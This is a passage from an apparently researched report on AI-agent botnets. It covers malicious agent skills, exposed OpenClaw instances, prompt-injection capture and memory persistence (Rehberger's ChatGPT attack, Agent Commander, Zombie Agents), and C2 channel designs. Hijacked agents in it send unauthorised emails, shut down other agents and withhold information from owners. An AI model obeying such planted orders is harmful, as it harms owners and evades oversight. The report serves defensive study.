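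Attackers' interest also varies a lot with the decoy. A general-purpose honeypot described by the SANS Internet Storm Center recorded just 52 probes for AI software between 10 March and 13 April 2026.

Two of these experiments came closer to hijacking agents. Some visitors to Vectoral's decoys tried to replace the model the server offered. Lenhard points out that an attacker who controlled a model's answers could change what software relying on them did, including any agent the owner had connected to that server. The decoys had no such agents connected.

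The other experiment used a decoy of Flowise, a platform on which companies build agents and link them to their databases. Sekoia, a security company, reported in October 2026 that an intruder stole the decoy's credentials and then tried to turn its agent into a hacking assistant by giving it real reconnaissance data to analyse. This may be the closest field researchers have come to watching a criminal give orders to someone else's agent. But it was one intruder on one decoy, and typing requests into an agent on a compromised server is much easier than keeping control of the agent from outside.

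### Malicious add-ons

Malicious skills have reached real users. Skills are packages of instructions and code that teach agents such as OpenClaw a new task. Most owners get them from a marketplace, such as OpenClaw's ClawHub. A malicious skill has an advantage over a malicious email because the owner has asked the agent to install it. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that a malicious skill, once installed, has complete control over the agent's identity, so it can act through any account the agent is logged in to.

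Early in 2026 Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or 12% of the marketplace, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*. Of these, 335 appeared to come from one campaign, so the high share does not imply many attackers. By November the security company Acronis had counted more than 575 malicious skills, Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*. ClawHub had grown much faster. Spira and colleagues put it at over 56,000 skills in their July study, so even if all 575 had been online at once, they would have made up about 1% of the marketplace.

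*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found at least one critical security issue in 13.4% of skills, but that percentage doesn't measure how many were malicious, because a careless programmer can also introduce a serious flaw. At least eight confirmed malicious skills were still on ClawHub when the study came out.

It's harder to say how many agents these skills reached. In February 2026 the security company Snyk found one that gave attackers remote access to the computer. Its report *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* says a variant had nearly 100 installations. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs found a family of credential-stealing skills with 1.7 million downloads. Downloads are a poor measure of victims, because one owner can download a skill many times and automated programs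 download skills too. Some of the 1.7 million downloads may also have been harmless, because the attackers copied legitimate skills and added the malicious code later.

A test by the security firm AIR suggests that capturing large numbers of agents is at least possible. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that AIR made a harmless fake skill that passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's own figure, reached 26,000 agents. AIR measured how far the skill spread but did not try to keep control of those agents.

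The criminal skills' behaviour once installed fits the sceptics' second argument rather well. The skills that Acronis counted delivered malware for Windows and macOS. Trend Micro found skills that installed a well-known password stealer for Macs, and Snyk's example opened a conventional remote connection. In each case the attacker got in through the agent and then relied on ordinary malware. The large campaign that Koi Security found was aimed at people who run OpenClaw around the clock, often on a dedicated computer such as a Mac mini. A computer that is always on would suit a botnet operator even without an agent installed.

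### How many agents and models are within reach

Several companies scan the internet for AI software that strangers can reach. The most recent figures come from Censys, which scans every public address in IPv4, the older and still most common address system, and records what software responds. Pogorelec (2026), in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*, reports that Censys found 164,088 addresses exposing AI-related software in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026, a rise of 63%. The count covers 44 products, including model servers and tools that connect models to company data.

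OpenClaw spread especially fast. Its first version with a control panel came out on 5 January 2026, and six days later Censys could see two panels. Three other counts followed within weeks. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* identified installations by the title of the panel's web page. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* gave a count from the security ratings company Bitsight, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gave one from Bitsight's competitor SecurityScorecard. Sabin's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026) has the latest number.

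| Who counted | When | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January 2026 | OpenClaw control panels | 21,639 |
| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February 2026 | OpenClaw installations seen during the period | more than 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard | early 2026 | OpenClaw installations | 40,214, on 28,663 addresses |
| Censys | 7 April 2026 | OpenClaw control panels | 85,478 |
| Censys | apparently July 2026 | OpenClaw control panels | more than 54,000 |
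| Censys | July 2026 | Addresses exposing any of 44 AI products | 267,915 |

If the last OpenClaw figure dates from July, more than a third of the exposed panels disappeared in about three months after April, either because owners closed them or because people lost interest in the software. An attacker who had captured agents through those panels could have lost many of them without any deliberate action by defenders.

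These totals depend heavily on method. SecurityScorecard's count would have been 29% lower if it had counted addresses instead of installations, since one address can host several. The often-quoted figure of 175,000 exposed Ollama servers, which Sysdig cites, is hard to reconcile with Censys's total. OpenClaw and the workflow tool n8n account for about 168,000 of Censys's addresses, which leaves roughly 100,000 for the other 42 products unless many addresses run more than one. The gap may exist because the Ollama figure includes every server that researchers saw over several months, while Censys counted servers at one moment.

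An exposed system also hasn't necessarily been captured, and Censys itself cautions that exposure doesn't prove a system is vulnerable or compromised (Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers*). Some exposed systems are certainly open to attack. In January, a security researcher found hundreds of exposed OpenClaw control interfaces through which an outsider could get at credentials and run commands (MITRE, 2026). SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the 40,214 installations it identified to earlier breach activity, but that is far from proof that anyone had hijacked the agents.

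The counts don't set an upper limit on the number of agents an attacker could hijack, either. They leave out ChatGPT and agents on laptops behind home routers, which can also read malicious emails. Nobody has a good estimate of how many agents have both useful credentials and a weakness that an attacker could exploit repeatedly.

### Recruitment in the laboratory

The July 2026 study by Spira and colleagues comes closest to measuring how easily attackers could recruit agents into a botnet. The researchers tested three personal agents from the OpenClaw family and six coding assistants in 18 setups, each a combination of application, model and type of attack. They ran each setup 20 times for the coding assistants and 10 times for the personal agents.

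A trial succeeded if the agent fetched the attacker's material and then followed the instructions in it. Some attacks were meant to run a program on the owner's computer, and others to misuse the agent's own tools. The success rate was 20% to 65% for coding assistants and 40% to 100% for personal agents.

The two steps failed at different rates in different products. Windsurf, a coding assistant, fetched the material in all 20 trials and ran the program in 13. Cursor fetched it in only seven of 20 but ran the program in five of those seven. Results also varied by model. OpenClaw misused its own tools in every trial with both Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but it ran the attacker's program in all ten trials with Sonnet 4.6 and in only four of ten with GPT-5.4.

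The percentages are rough because there were so few trials. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as about 70%, and four out of 20 with anything from about 6% to 44%. The researchers also chose requests that they knew could go wrong, and an attacker can capture an agent only if its owner first makes that kind of request, so 40% and 100% don't measure the share of all agents that an attacker could capture.

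In separate tests, one coding assistant got the right item 93.4% of the time when it searched the web before downloading, but in only four of 442 cases when it skipped the search. The maker of an assistant could require that search without waiting for a better model.

Spira and colleagues showed that recruitment into a botnet is possible, but they did not build one. In their trials on coding assistants, the agents ran a program that copied fake credentials to the researchers' own server. No single operator controlled a group of machines, and the trials did not test how long an attacker could keep control. The researchers told the affected companies before publishing.

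If a criminal used this route to install a conventional bot, the cost of the model would hardly matter. It would be a serious concern only if the operator wanted to keep using the agent itself.

### A worked example of the bill

Suppose that carrying out one order takes 200,000 tokens, counting everything the model reads and writes along the way, and that the model costs $3 per million tokens. The order then costs $0.60. If an operator has 1,000 hijacked agents and gives each of them ten orders a day, the total is

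1,000 × 10 × $0.60 = $6,000 a day,

or about $2.2 million a year. The total rises and falls with the price, so a model at $1 per million tokens would bring it down to $2,000 a day and one at $15 would push it up to $30,000. (Providers usually charge more for what a model writes than for what it reads, so a single price is a simplification.)

Lee expected this cost to restrain attackers, but when agents are hijacked, their owners pay it, at $6 a day each, or $180 a month. Someone whose bill rose from $20 to $200 a month would probably look into it. A company whose agents already cost thousands a month might not notice the increase in its total. Owners on a flat monthly plan wouldn't get a larger bill, though they might reach their usage limit sooner. Owners who host their own model would pay for more electricity and get slower answers.

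So the bill limits how much an operator can use each agent more than how many agents the operator can have. At one order a day, each owner in the example would pay $18 a month. One order a day might be enough to search a mailbox now and then, but not for a long intrusion.

Thieves who take model time to use or resell behave quite differently, and their victims do notice. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports Google's November 2026 warning that a business can run up a bill of $100,000 within minutes. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a higher figure from the same warning. $100,000 could pay for the 1,000 agents in the example to work for nearly 17 days.

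Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* advises companies to monitor how much AI their staff use, set quotas for different roles and raise an alert when usage jumps. A quota for each agent would be more useful against a botnet than a limit on the company's total spending, because $6 a day stands out against one agent's usual costs but is easy to miss on a large invoice.

Attackers who steal a model avoid paying for it, but it may still refuse to help them. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November 2026, describes a lone operator in Taiwan who ran 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Commercial models helped to build the system but repeatedly refused to find or exploit weaknesses. The operator resorted to running models with their safeguards removed on local hardware, where they made frequent mistakes and were short of computing power. Using somebody else's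 hardware would have eased the shortage, but hijacked agents running on commercial models might also have refused.

### What operators would gain, and what criminals sell

Operators could use any accounts and databases connected to a hijacked agent. Emily Austin, a researcher at Censys, told Sabin that the exposed tools "talk to some really sensitive systems". n8n, for example, stores credentials for every service its owner has connected to it. Conventional malware can steal many of the same credentials, so the advantage of hijacking an agent is that it already has working connections to these services and is expected to use them.

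Unlike a hijacked camera or router, a hijacked agent also comes with a model that somebody else pays for. So far, access to that model is what criminals have learned to sell. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) of Pillar Security describe attackers who looked for exposed AI systems and sold access to them through a commercial marketplace. Pillar's decoy recorded 35,000 attack sessions from several groups in 40 days. The marketplace offered access to more than 30 model providers, according to Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. Lenhard describes a wider trade that resells American models at a steep discount, using stolen keys and accounts that the sellers register in bulk.

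No published investigation appears to describe a similar market for captured agents. One reason may be that agents are harder to sell than model access, since working keys are largely interchangeable but an agent's value depends on whose mailbox it can read. However, criminals already sell access to individual company networks and could presumably sell a well-connected agent the same way.

The absence of such a market somewhat supports the sceptics, since criminals have had more than a year of public demonstrations to learn from. That support is limited because most of the field evidence comes from decoy model servers, which attract people who want models. Someone who had quietly taken over a few hundred email assistants would have no reason to visit one.

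## How operators send orders: command and control designs

Botnet operators have used four main designs for command and control (C2), which differ mostly in where the operator leaves orders for bots to collect. That location largely determines who can find or remove the orders. In most public demonstrations with AI agents, the agent has read its orders from a website or document, which resembles a design that conventional malware uses.

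### A central server

In the simplest design, the operator keeps orders on one or a few servers, and each bot stores the servers' addresses and collects new orders when it next checks in. Defenders can find the addresses by running a captured copy of the malware and watching where it connects. The hosting company or a court can then shut the servers down.

The bots in Rustock, a spam botnet that Microsoft estimated at more than a million machines, relied on numerical internet addresses written into the malware, according to Microsoft's *Taking Down Botnets* (2011). Microsoft obtained a court order and took servers from five hosting providers in seven US cities, partly so that the operators could not quickly move the botnet elsewhere. Joe Stewart of the security company Dell SecureWorks had been monitoring 26 of Rustock's control networks, and on the afternoon of 16 March 2011 he told the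 security news site Krebs on Security (2011) that none of them was responding.

Rustock stopped sending spam the day its servers were taken down. eWeek's *Rustock Botnet Size Nearly Halved Since Server Takedown* reports that Microsoft later estimated the botnet at less than half its former size, and that it was still inactive. The remaining machines were still infected but no longer received orders.

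Rustock had been sending spam for about three years by then, so an exposed channel can last for years if nobody makes the effort to seize it.

### Domain names generated by a formula

An operator can keep changing the domain where bots collect their orders. Each day the bots use a formula to calculate a new list of domain names, then try to contact them. The operator uses the same formula to pick a name, registers it in advance and leaves an order there. Seizing that domain achieves little, because the bots will have a new list the next day.

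The formula is also a weakness, because every bot carries a copy that researchers can analyse. They did this with Conficker, a worm that spread widely in 2008 and 2009. According to Microsoft's *The story of Conficker* (2009), they worked out the formulas of its first two variants soon after each appeared and began registering the domain names before the operators could. The two variants together produced 500 names a day under eight endings such as .com and .cn. Registering them all commercially would have cost thousands of dollars a day indefinitely, so the researchers needed help from the organisations that run the endings.

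Registering a name also lets defenders see the bots. CAIDA, an internet research centre, noted that anyone who registered one of Conficker's names could record which machines tried to contact it. A server that defenders run to receive the contacts bots meant for their operator is called a sinkhole. CAIDA also said that whoever registered the names could command Conficker, but this is true only of bots that don't check who wrote an order.

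Conficker's author responded with a third variant that generated 50,000 names a day, a hundred times as many. The Conficker Working Group's *Lessons Learned* (2010) reports that the group, a coalition of companies, researchers and officials, had less than three weeks to coordinate with over 100 countries. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) describes the resulting routine. Each month the group sent the operators of 110 domain endings a list of the names due over the next several months. Automated checks then confirmed that each name had been blocked before its due date.

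Defenders have to block about 18 million domain names a year because the operator needs only one to get through. Even so, the Working Group considers its biggest success to be keeping Conficker's author from gaining control of the botnet.

Blocking the domain names evidently did not cut Conficker's author off completely. The author still updated nearly a million machines to the third variant, according to Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker*. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* adds that this variant began using peer-to-peer communication, and that another variant became active on already infected machines around 1 April 2009.

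### Peer-to-peer networks

In a peer-to-peer botnet, each bot keeps a list of other bots and periodically contacts some of them. The operator gives an order to a few bots, and it spreads as others contact them. Defenders have no central server to seize or domain name to block.

The best measurements come from *SoK* (Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, 2013), which compares peer-to-peer botnets active between 2007 and 2012. Waledac bots contacted their neighbours every 30 seconds, and Sality bots every 40 minutes. An order that has to pass through five Sality bots in turn may take more than three hours to reach the last one, while an operator with a central server can be quicker.

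The operator also cannot keep outsiders from joining, because bots in these networks cannot verify that a neighbour is a real bot. Verification would require a central authority, which the design avoids. Researchers can therefore join and observe the network, either by crawling it, requesting each bot's list of neighbours, or by adding a sensor, a fake bot that waits for others to make contact.

Crawlers and sensors give very different estimates of a botnet's size. In 24 hours, a crawler found 22,351 internet addresses in the larger of Sality's two networks, while a sensor recorded contact from 912,090. Most of the difference comes from machines that can contact others but can't be contacted themselves because they are behind home routers or firewalls. An estimate that counts only the bots that respond to a crawler can be too low by a factor of about 100.

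Addresses are also an imperfect measure because many machines change addresses during a day. For the Zeus botnet, the sensor recorded 193,495 addresses but only about 140,000 distinct machines.

To disable a peer-to-peer botnet, defenders usually try to replace the entries in the bots' lists until every bot knows a sinkhole and no other bot it can reach. They also have to deal with any backup channel. Rossow and colleagues built prototypes of such attacks and tried them on the four families still active in November 2012:

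| Family | Addresses seen in 24 hours | Backup channel | Resistance to sinkholing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus | 193,495 | Fixed addresses, then generated domain names | High |
| Sality | about 1 million, in two networks | None built in | High |
| ZeroAccess (second version) | about 1.4 million, in four networks | None built in | Low |
| Kelihos (third version) | 15,017, from crawling only | Domain names that led to other infected machines | Low |

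Sality's bots rated their neighbours by how reliably they answered and kept the ones with good ratings, so a newcomer could not easily push them out. Zeus's bots blocked any address that contacted them too often. If a Zeus bot went seven days without an update, it turned to its backup channels, so a sinkhole would work only temporarily unless defenders closed those channels too. These assessments rest on small trials and study of the malware, since the researchers did not try to take down the live botnets.

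All four families also used digital signatures, which let a bot check that an order came from its operator. The researchers could get around the botnets' encryption because the keys were inside the malware, but they could not forge new orders. The older Storm botnet had no signatures, and researchers showed in 2008 that anybody could have made its bots run a program.

Defenders can take over a botnet's bots and still leave people who know how to build a new one, as happened with Kelihos. Researchers sinkholed the first version in September 2011 and the second in March 2012. A third version followed and was still running that November, with much the same design and weaknesses.

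How long a botnet lasted depended only partly on how hard it was to disrupt. Sality had been active for five years and was hard to disrupt, but ZeroAccess had also survived longer than most, although Rossow and colleagues thought it fairly easy to sinkhole. Hijacked agents might therefore last even if their channels would be easy to remove.

### Channels inside legitimate services

An operator can also leave orders in an account on a service that many companies already use, and the bot collects them as a customer would. Someone watching the victim's network sees a connection to a familiar company, and blocking the whole service would interrupt people's work.

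Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes a backdoor of the same name, a program that gives an intruder hidden access to a computer. Its operators sent it commands through OpenAI's Assistants service, which developers use to build custom AI assistants. The backdoor fetched messages from an OpenAI account, carried out the commands in them on the infected computer and posted the results back to the account, all without involving an AI model. The operators encrypted the messages, so OpenAI could not read them directly.

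Microsoft's incident response team found the SesameOp backdoor in July 2025 while investigating a break-in. The intruders had been in the network for several months and were running commands through hidden programs on internal servers. After discovering those programs, the team searched for developer tools that were loading unusual components, which led it to the backdoor. The investigators could make sense of the traffic to OpenAI only after they had found the malware on the infected computers.

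Microsoft told OpenAI, which disabled a key and an account that it believed the intruders had used. OpenAI's review confirmed that the account had not interacted with its models. Microsoft describes the case as misuse of ordinary features, which means there was no flaw to repair, and someone could in principle have done the same with another account. (OpenAI was already due to retire the Assistants service in August 2026.)

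Disabling the account was far easier than seizing Rustock's servers, but the provider did it only after someone else had found the malware. SesameOp was also an espionage tool used in a single investigated intrusion, not a large botnet. The case shows that the design works and that a provider can shut an account quickly once it knows which one. It gives little evidence of how an operator with thousands of bots would cope with losing accounts every week.

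### AI agents that read their orders

SesameOp's operators used an AI service to carry orders to conventional malware. When the bot is a hijacked agent, the model itself reads the orders. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attack techniques, lists the two methods separately. Its entry for AI services, added in December 2025, cites SesameOp and is rated "Realized", meaning that real attackers have used the technique. The entry for AI agents, added in January 2026, still had the lower rating "Demonstrated" in the July 2026 edition, which suggests that MITRE knew of convincing tests but no criminal case.

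Johann Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT remains the clearest public example. He reported it to OpenAI in October 2024 and published the details in 2025 in *AI Domination*, a post on his site, Embrace The Red. The victim asked ChatGPT to look at a web page, and ChatGPT saved instructions from that page in its long-term memory. After that, whenever the victim began a conversation, ChatGPT visited a page on the code-sharing site GitHub and followed the order Rehberger had posted there.

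The first order changed the name that ChatGPT had stored for the victim. Further orders added other false memories, and a later one had ChatGPT draw a picture based on them. By then, ChatGPT's memory listed the user as Neo, aged 102. The picture was harmless, but Rehberger could choose each order after the capture and build on earlier ones.

OpenAI had restricted which websites ChatGPT could visit in this situation, but it allowed GitHub, where anyone can post. The restriction left an operator fewer places to leave orders, but it did not stop the attack.

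Rehberger could send orders through GitHub but could not use it to retrieve stolen data, because only Microsoft, which owns GitHub, can read its visitor logs. He found a second permitted service for retrieving the data. Microsoft owned that service too, so it alone could have closed the channel in both directions.

Rehberger advised OpenAI to ask users before saving a memory, and to stop ChatGPT from using tools automatically once a conversation contained outside material. A prompt would have given the victim a chance to notice the hijacking, though people who approve many such requests tend to stop reading them.

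Rehberger wrote that the work established "the foundational elements of a novel kind of botnet". That is a fair description, though he didn't test what would happen once OpenAI and GitHub responded. He has since built a more developed system for commanding agents, which he describes in Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander*.

Two experiments from early 2026 reached similar results with other agents. In one, summarised by MITRE, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used a malicious web page to capture an OpenClaw agent. The attack added lasting instructions to the material the model receives in future sessions, and the attacker could then send new commands from a remote server. This is close to the central-server design, with an agent in place of the conventional bot.

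*Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested whether someone who did not own an agent could keep influencing it through an outside document that could be edited later. The agent accepted the document as a set of rules, then tried to shut down other agents, remove people from a chat server and send emails that its owner had not authorised. It also shared the document with other agents without being asked. Any agent that adopted the rules would look for orders in the same document, so sharing it could recruit more agents for the operator.

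Other researchers have shown that conventional malware could use AI assistants as relays for its orders.

### Who can see and remove the orders

The table compares the four botnet designs with agents that read orders from a page or document.

| Where orders sit | Who can see them | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| On the operator's server (Rustock) | The hosting company, and researchers who run a captured bot | The hosting company or a court |
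| At one of many generated domain names (Conficker) | Researchers who know the formula; if they register a name, they can also count the bots | The organisations that run the domain endings, if they all cooperate |
| On the bots themselves (Zeus, Sality, Kelihos) | Researchers who join the network and have studied the malware | Nobody at a single point; defenders have to separate the bots from one another |
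| In an account on a legitimate service (SesameOp) | The service can see the account, but encryption may hide the orders | The service |
| On a page or in a document that an agent reads (Rehberger's attack) | The website, the model provider, and the owner if the agent keeps good records | The website; the provider or owner can also stop the agent from reading it |

Each design balances ease of command against resistance to seizure. Rustock's operators could reach all their bots easily, but they lost them all at once. The operators of Zeus and Sality were much harder to cut off, but they had to run a slow network that researchers could enter. Generated domain names fall between these two designs. They take the operator little effort to use, but defenders can counter them only with a great deal of work and coordination.

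An operator who posts orders on a legitimate service gets the convenience of a central server without having to run one, but the company that runs the service can remove the orders on its own. Microsoft needed a lawsuit, a court order and US marshals to disconnect Rustock, whereas OpenAI could disable SesameOp's account itself. If hijacked agents take their orders from public websites, companies such as GitHub and the model providers will make most of the important decisions about stopping them.

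A website's owner may not know that the site hosts an order for hijacked agents. The owner sees a page of ordinary text and some visitors, and can't easily tell that the visitors are obeying what they read. The agents' owners and the model provider are best placed to notice, so removal depends on one of them investigating and then telling the website's owner. SesameOp followed this pattern, and the intruders had several months before the investigation began.

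Botnet history suggests that operators change designs when defenders get good at removing the old one. Researchers tracked and attacked the early, centralised versions of Zeus so often that a peer-to-peer version appeared in 2011. Conficker's author multiplied the number of domain names the worm generated after the first effort to block them. An operator of hijacked agents would probably start with a simple channel, such as a public page, and would have little reason to use a more difficult one until websites started removing those pages quickly. Closing an early channel would therefore be weak evidence that later ones will be as easy to close.

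### Where the comparison with botnets fails

A conventional bot can check for orders at any hour. Rehberger originally planned a daily check-in for his ChatGPT bot, but it checked only when its owner started a conversation. If the owner had gone on holiday, the operator could not have reached it. Agents that start themselves on a timer are closer to conventional bots. Bots that wait for their owners would be nearly useless to an operator who needs thousands of them to act in the same minute, for instance to flood a website. A delay of a day may not matter for reading mail or copying documents.

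Orders to an agent are also harder to conceal from the company running the model. Conventional malware can decrypt an order on the infected machine, as SesameOp did, so the order stays encrypted while it passes through other services. A hijacked agent has to give its model the order in a form the model can interpret, so the model provider receives it along with everything else the agent reads. An owner who hosts the model can record the order. Defenders could look for it there, though it would be hard to recognise among thousands of legitimate requests. The agent's own account of its work isn't a reliable way to find the order, since MITRE warns that an attacker may instruct the agent to withhold information.

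Every active family that Rossow and colleagues studied signed its orders, so a researcher who got into the network still couldn't give the bots new ones. Rehberger's attack didn't use signatures. ChatGPT followed whatever instruction it found on the expected page, so anyone who controlled the page could direct the assistant. GitHub could have deleted the order or, at least technically, replaced it with a harmless one.

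Defenders might go further and order the agents to clean themselves up. Rossow and colleagues discuss a similar idea for conventional botnets, where law enforcement captures the operator's command system and uses it to send a clean-up order. They also note that remotely disinfecting strangers' machines is ethically contentious because it could damage the machines. Agents add another risk because a model has to interpret the order, and it might delete more than the attacker's instructions or leave some of them in place.

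Orders to a hijacked agent are harder to block than orders to a botnet like Rustock, because they can arrive through websites and documents the agent needs for its work. No ordinary business needed to contact Rustock's servers, so a company that blocked them lost nothing. A software company can hardly block GitHub, and an agent that can't read outside web pages or documents is much less useful to its owner. The owner could limit the agent to particular pages, but many people use an agent because they don't know in advance what it will need to read.

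Closing the page that hijacked an agent does not remove any conventional malware the agent has installed, as agents did in several of the cases collected by Brodt and colleagues. That malware has its own command channel, which may use any of the older designs.

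## Whether a hijacked agent keeps obeying

Every botnet loses bots as owners restart, repair or replace their machines, but it can stay large if the operator captures new bots about as fast as the old ones drop out. Botnets made of AI agents can also lose bots in another way, because a hijacked agent may keep running and reading the operator's orders without carrying them out.

### How Mirai stayed large

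Mirai was a botnet of home routers, cameras and video recorders whose attacks in October 2016 disrupted sites including Amazon, Netflix and Twitter. Antonakakis, April and colleagues followed it for seven months in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017). Mirai is a useful test case because its hold on each device was so weak. To hide itself, it deleted its own program file after infecting a device, so an owner could remove the infection by restarting the device.

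The Mirai botnet infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and later held steady at 200,000 to 300,000. Each bot continually scanned the internet for devices with factory-set passwords and reported them to a server, which infected them. A restart removed the malware but left the password unchanged, so the device could be reinfected the next time a bot scanned it. Reinfection is probably the main reason the botnet kept its size, although some owners may not have restarted their devices for months.

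Mirai peaked at about 600,000 devices in late November 2016, after one version began exploiting a flaw in certain routers, and had fallen to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. The losses were concentrated in a few networks. The number of bots on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5%, or more than 38,000, which suggested to Antonakakis and colleagues that some network operators had taken action. Deutsche Telekom had also patched its customers' routers soon after the November attack. Devices had been restarting all along without the botnet shrinking, so the decline probably came from measures that stopped them from being captured again.

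These totals also combine the botnets of many rival operators. Mirai's author released the code in September 2016, and the researchers later found 33 separate groups of command servers. Mirai also removed competing malware from the devices it infected, including other versions of itself. The original botnet was the largest until mid-October, when newer ones overtook it. So an individual operator could be losing devices even while the total stayed steady.

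Device makers have not stopped this method of recruitment. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* finds that it still works largely unchanged nearly ten years after Mirai's code came out.

### The arithmetic of replacement

A simple rule describes how loss and capture together set the size of a botnet:

N(t+1) = (1 − c)N(t) + r

Here N(t) is the number of bots in week t, c is the share lost each week, and r is the number newly captured each week. Suppose an operator has 10,000 hijacked agents and loses 20% of them a week. Without any new captures, the number after ten weeks is

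10,000 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 1,070.

If the operator captures 500 new agents a week, it controls about 3,300 after ten weeks, and the number then settles near 2,500. At that point weekly losses (cN) equal weekly captures (r), so N = r/c = 500/0.2 = 2,500. The starting number doesn't affect this level, so an operator who began with 100 agents would eventually reach 2,500 too.

An agent in this example serves the operator for five weeks on average, so a botnet can last for years even though no single agent does. Defenders could shrink the botnet to 1,250 agents either by doubling the weekly loss rate to 40% or by halving the captures to 250 a week.

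All of these figures are invented, and no published study appears to have measured c or r for hijacked agents. The rule also assumes a steady rate of loss, which fits Mirai better than it fits agents. The devices Mirai infected came from dozens of manufacturers, many of which had no good way to distribute a fix. Thousands of agents may depend on one product, so a single fix could free most of them within days and close the route the operator used to capture them. If such a fix freed 90% of the 2,500 agents and ended new captures, the operator would have 250 left, and about 27 after ten more weeks at the old loss rate. The operator could then recover only by finding a new way to capture agents.

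### Where control of an agent can survive

An attacker's control can survive in several places, and only some of them depend on the model's obedience:

| Place | What the attacker leaves there | Does the model have to obey? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Instructions among the agent's notes on its owner and past work | Yes, every time |
| Settings | Instructions in the material that defines how the agent behaves | Yes, every time |
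| Scheduled tasks | A job that starts the agent at set times | Yes; the timer only makes sure that the agent starts |
| Credentials | Nothing on the agent, since the attacker has copied a key or login | No |
| Host | A conventional bot on the computer where the agent runs | No |

An operator may hold several of these at once. If an agent hands over a mailbox password in its first week and then stops following orders, the operator loses the agent but can still read the mail. The evidence on obedience therefore helps estimate how long an operator can use the agent itself, but is much less useful for estimating how long the owner remains at risk.

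### Obedience after the first session

In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often a hijacked agent keeps doing what the attacker wants. They built web-browsing agents on two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, and gave them two types of memory. One was a rolling record that dropped the oldest material when full. The other was a database of 3,000 entries, from which the software retrieved whatever seemed relevant to the task.

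The researchers first gave the agents tasks that led them to a web page containing the attacker's instructions. They then gave the agents 20 rounds of ordinary tasks unrelated to that page. The success rate is the share of those later rounds in which the agent carried out the attacker's command, averaged over three runs.

Standard prompt injections disappeared from the rolling record once newer work pushed them out. The researchers designed their own instructions to avoid this, and these remained after all 20 rounds. But the agent did not always act on instructions it could still see, and how often it did depended greatly on the form of its memory. The attack succeeded in about 77% of rounds when the memory kept past work word for word, about 12% when it stored the agent's reflections on its work, and between about 3% and 15% when it stored condensed lessons. Summarising had removed much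 of the attacker's text as noise.

The team also tried three defences that change the prompt's wording or layout, such as telling the model not to obey anything in outside text. The attack's success rate stayed above 60% with each of them, a drop of only about 10 to 15 points. Summarising, which developers add to make agents work better, weakened the attacker's control far more than warnings written for that purpose.

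Yang and colleagues reject summarising as a defence because, as they correctly note, a 15% success rate still leaves the owner exposed. How useful that rate is to an operator depends on how obedience is distributed among the agents, which the averages don't show. If every agent obeys about one order in seven, an operator who sends 20 orders has a 96% chance of getting at least one result from any given agent. If about one agent in seven always obeys and the rest never do, repeating the order gains nothing, but the operator has a small group of dependable bots.

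The design favoured the attacker in several ways. The bait tasks ensured that the agents met the malicious page, and the agents with a database went through 300 rounds of them, so the experiment doesn't show how often an attacker would capture an agent by chance. Both models were light, inexpensive versions. During the 20 rounds of tasks that followed, no owner looked through the memory, and nobody updated the model or repaired the software, as might happen over 20 days of real use. The 77% is a decent estimate of how well these two models obey shortly after capture, but it can't be converted into a weekly loss rate.

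### Partial obedience in Agent Commander

Rehberger's later experiments were less formal, but they used products that people run. In March 2026 Embrace The Red described Agent Commander, a server that hijacked agents contact regularly for orders written in plain language. Rehberger hijacked three products, OpenClaw, Kimi Claw and NanoClaw, through a document, an email and a web page. The email worked without any action from the owner. Rehberger then had the OpenClaw agent open an inbox, take a screenshot and send it back.

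Rehberger added the check-in to routine jobs that these agents run on a timer, so the operator doesn't have to wait for the owner to start a conversation, as the ChatGPT bot's operator did.

The agents were not very dependable, though. Some followed only part of their instructions, which Rehberger saw most often with the text that first captured them. One followed the instructions for a while and then ignored them entirely. Another noticed the change that the attack had made some time after the capture, while it was condensing the day's notes into a summary for its memory. Yang and colleagues found that summaries also tend to lose the attacker's text.

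Rehberger doesn't say how many agents or trials these observations come from, so they show what can happen but not how often. They fit his general expectation that attackers will lose precise control over what their bots do. But he also conjectures that an agent which has followed a malicious routine many times may come to treat it as something its owner wants. If so, the agents that survive the first few days would be the most obedient. Nobody seems to have tested this.

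The model made a clear difference: Claude Opus 4.6 was better at catching the attacks, although after some testing Rehberger found ways past it that worked reliably. Owners often give routine jobs to a cheaper model, which he thinks makes an agent easier to hijack and less likely to notice the hijacking afterwards. He advises owners worried about the bill to run the jobs less often and keep the better model. He also found that NanoClaw defaulted to a very old model that was easy to attack. An owner may believe that an agent runs on the latest model when an older one does part of its work.

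### How well newer models resist

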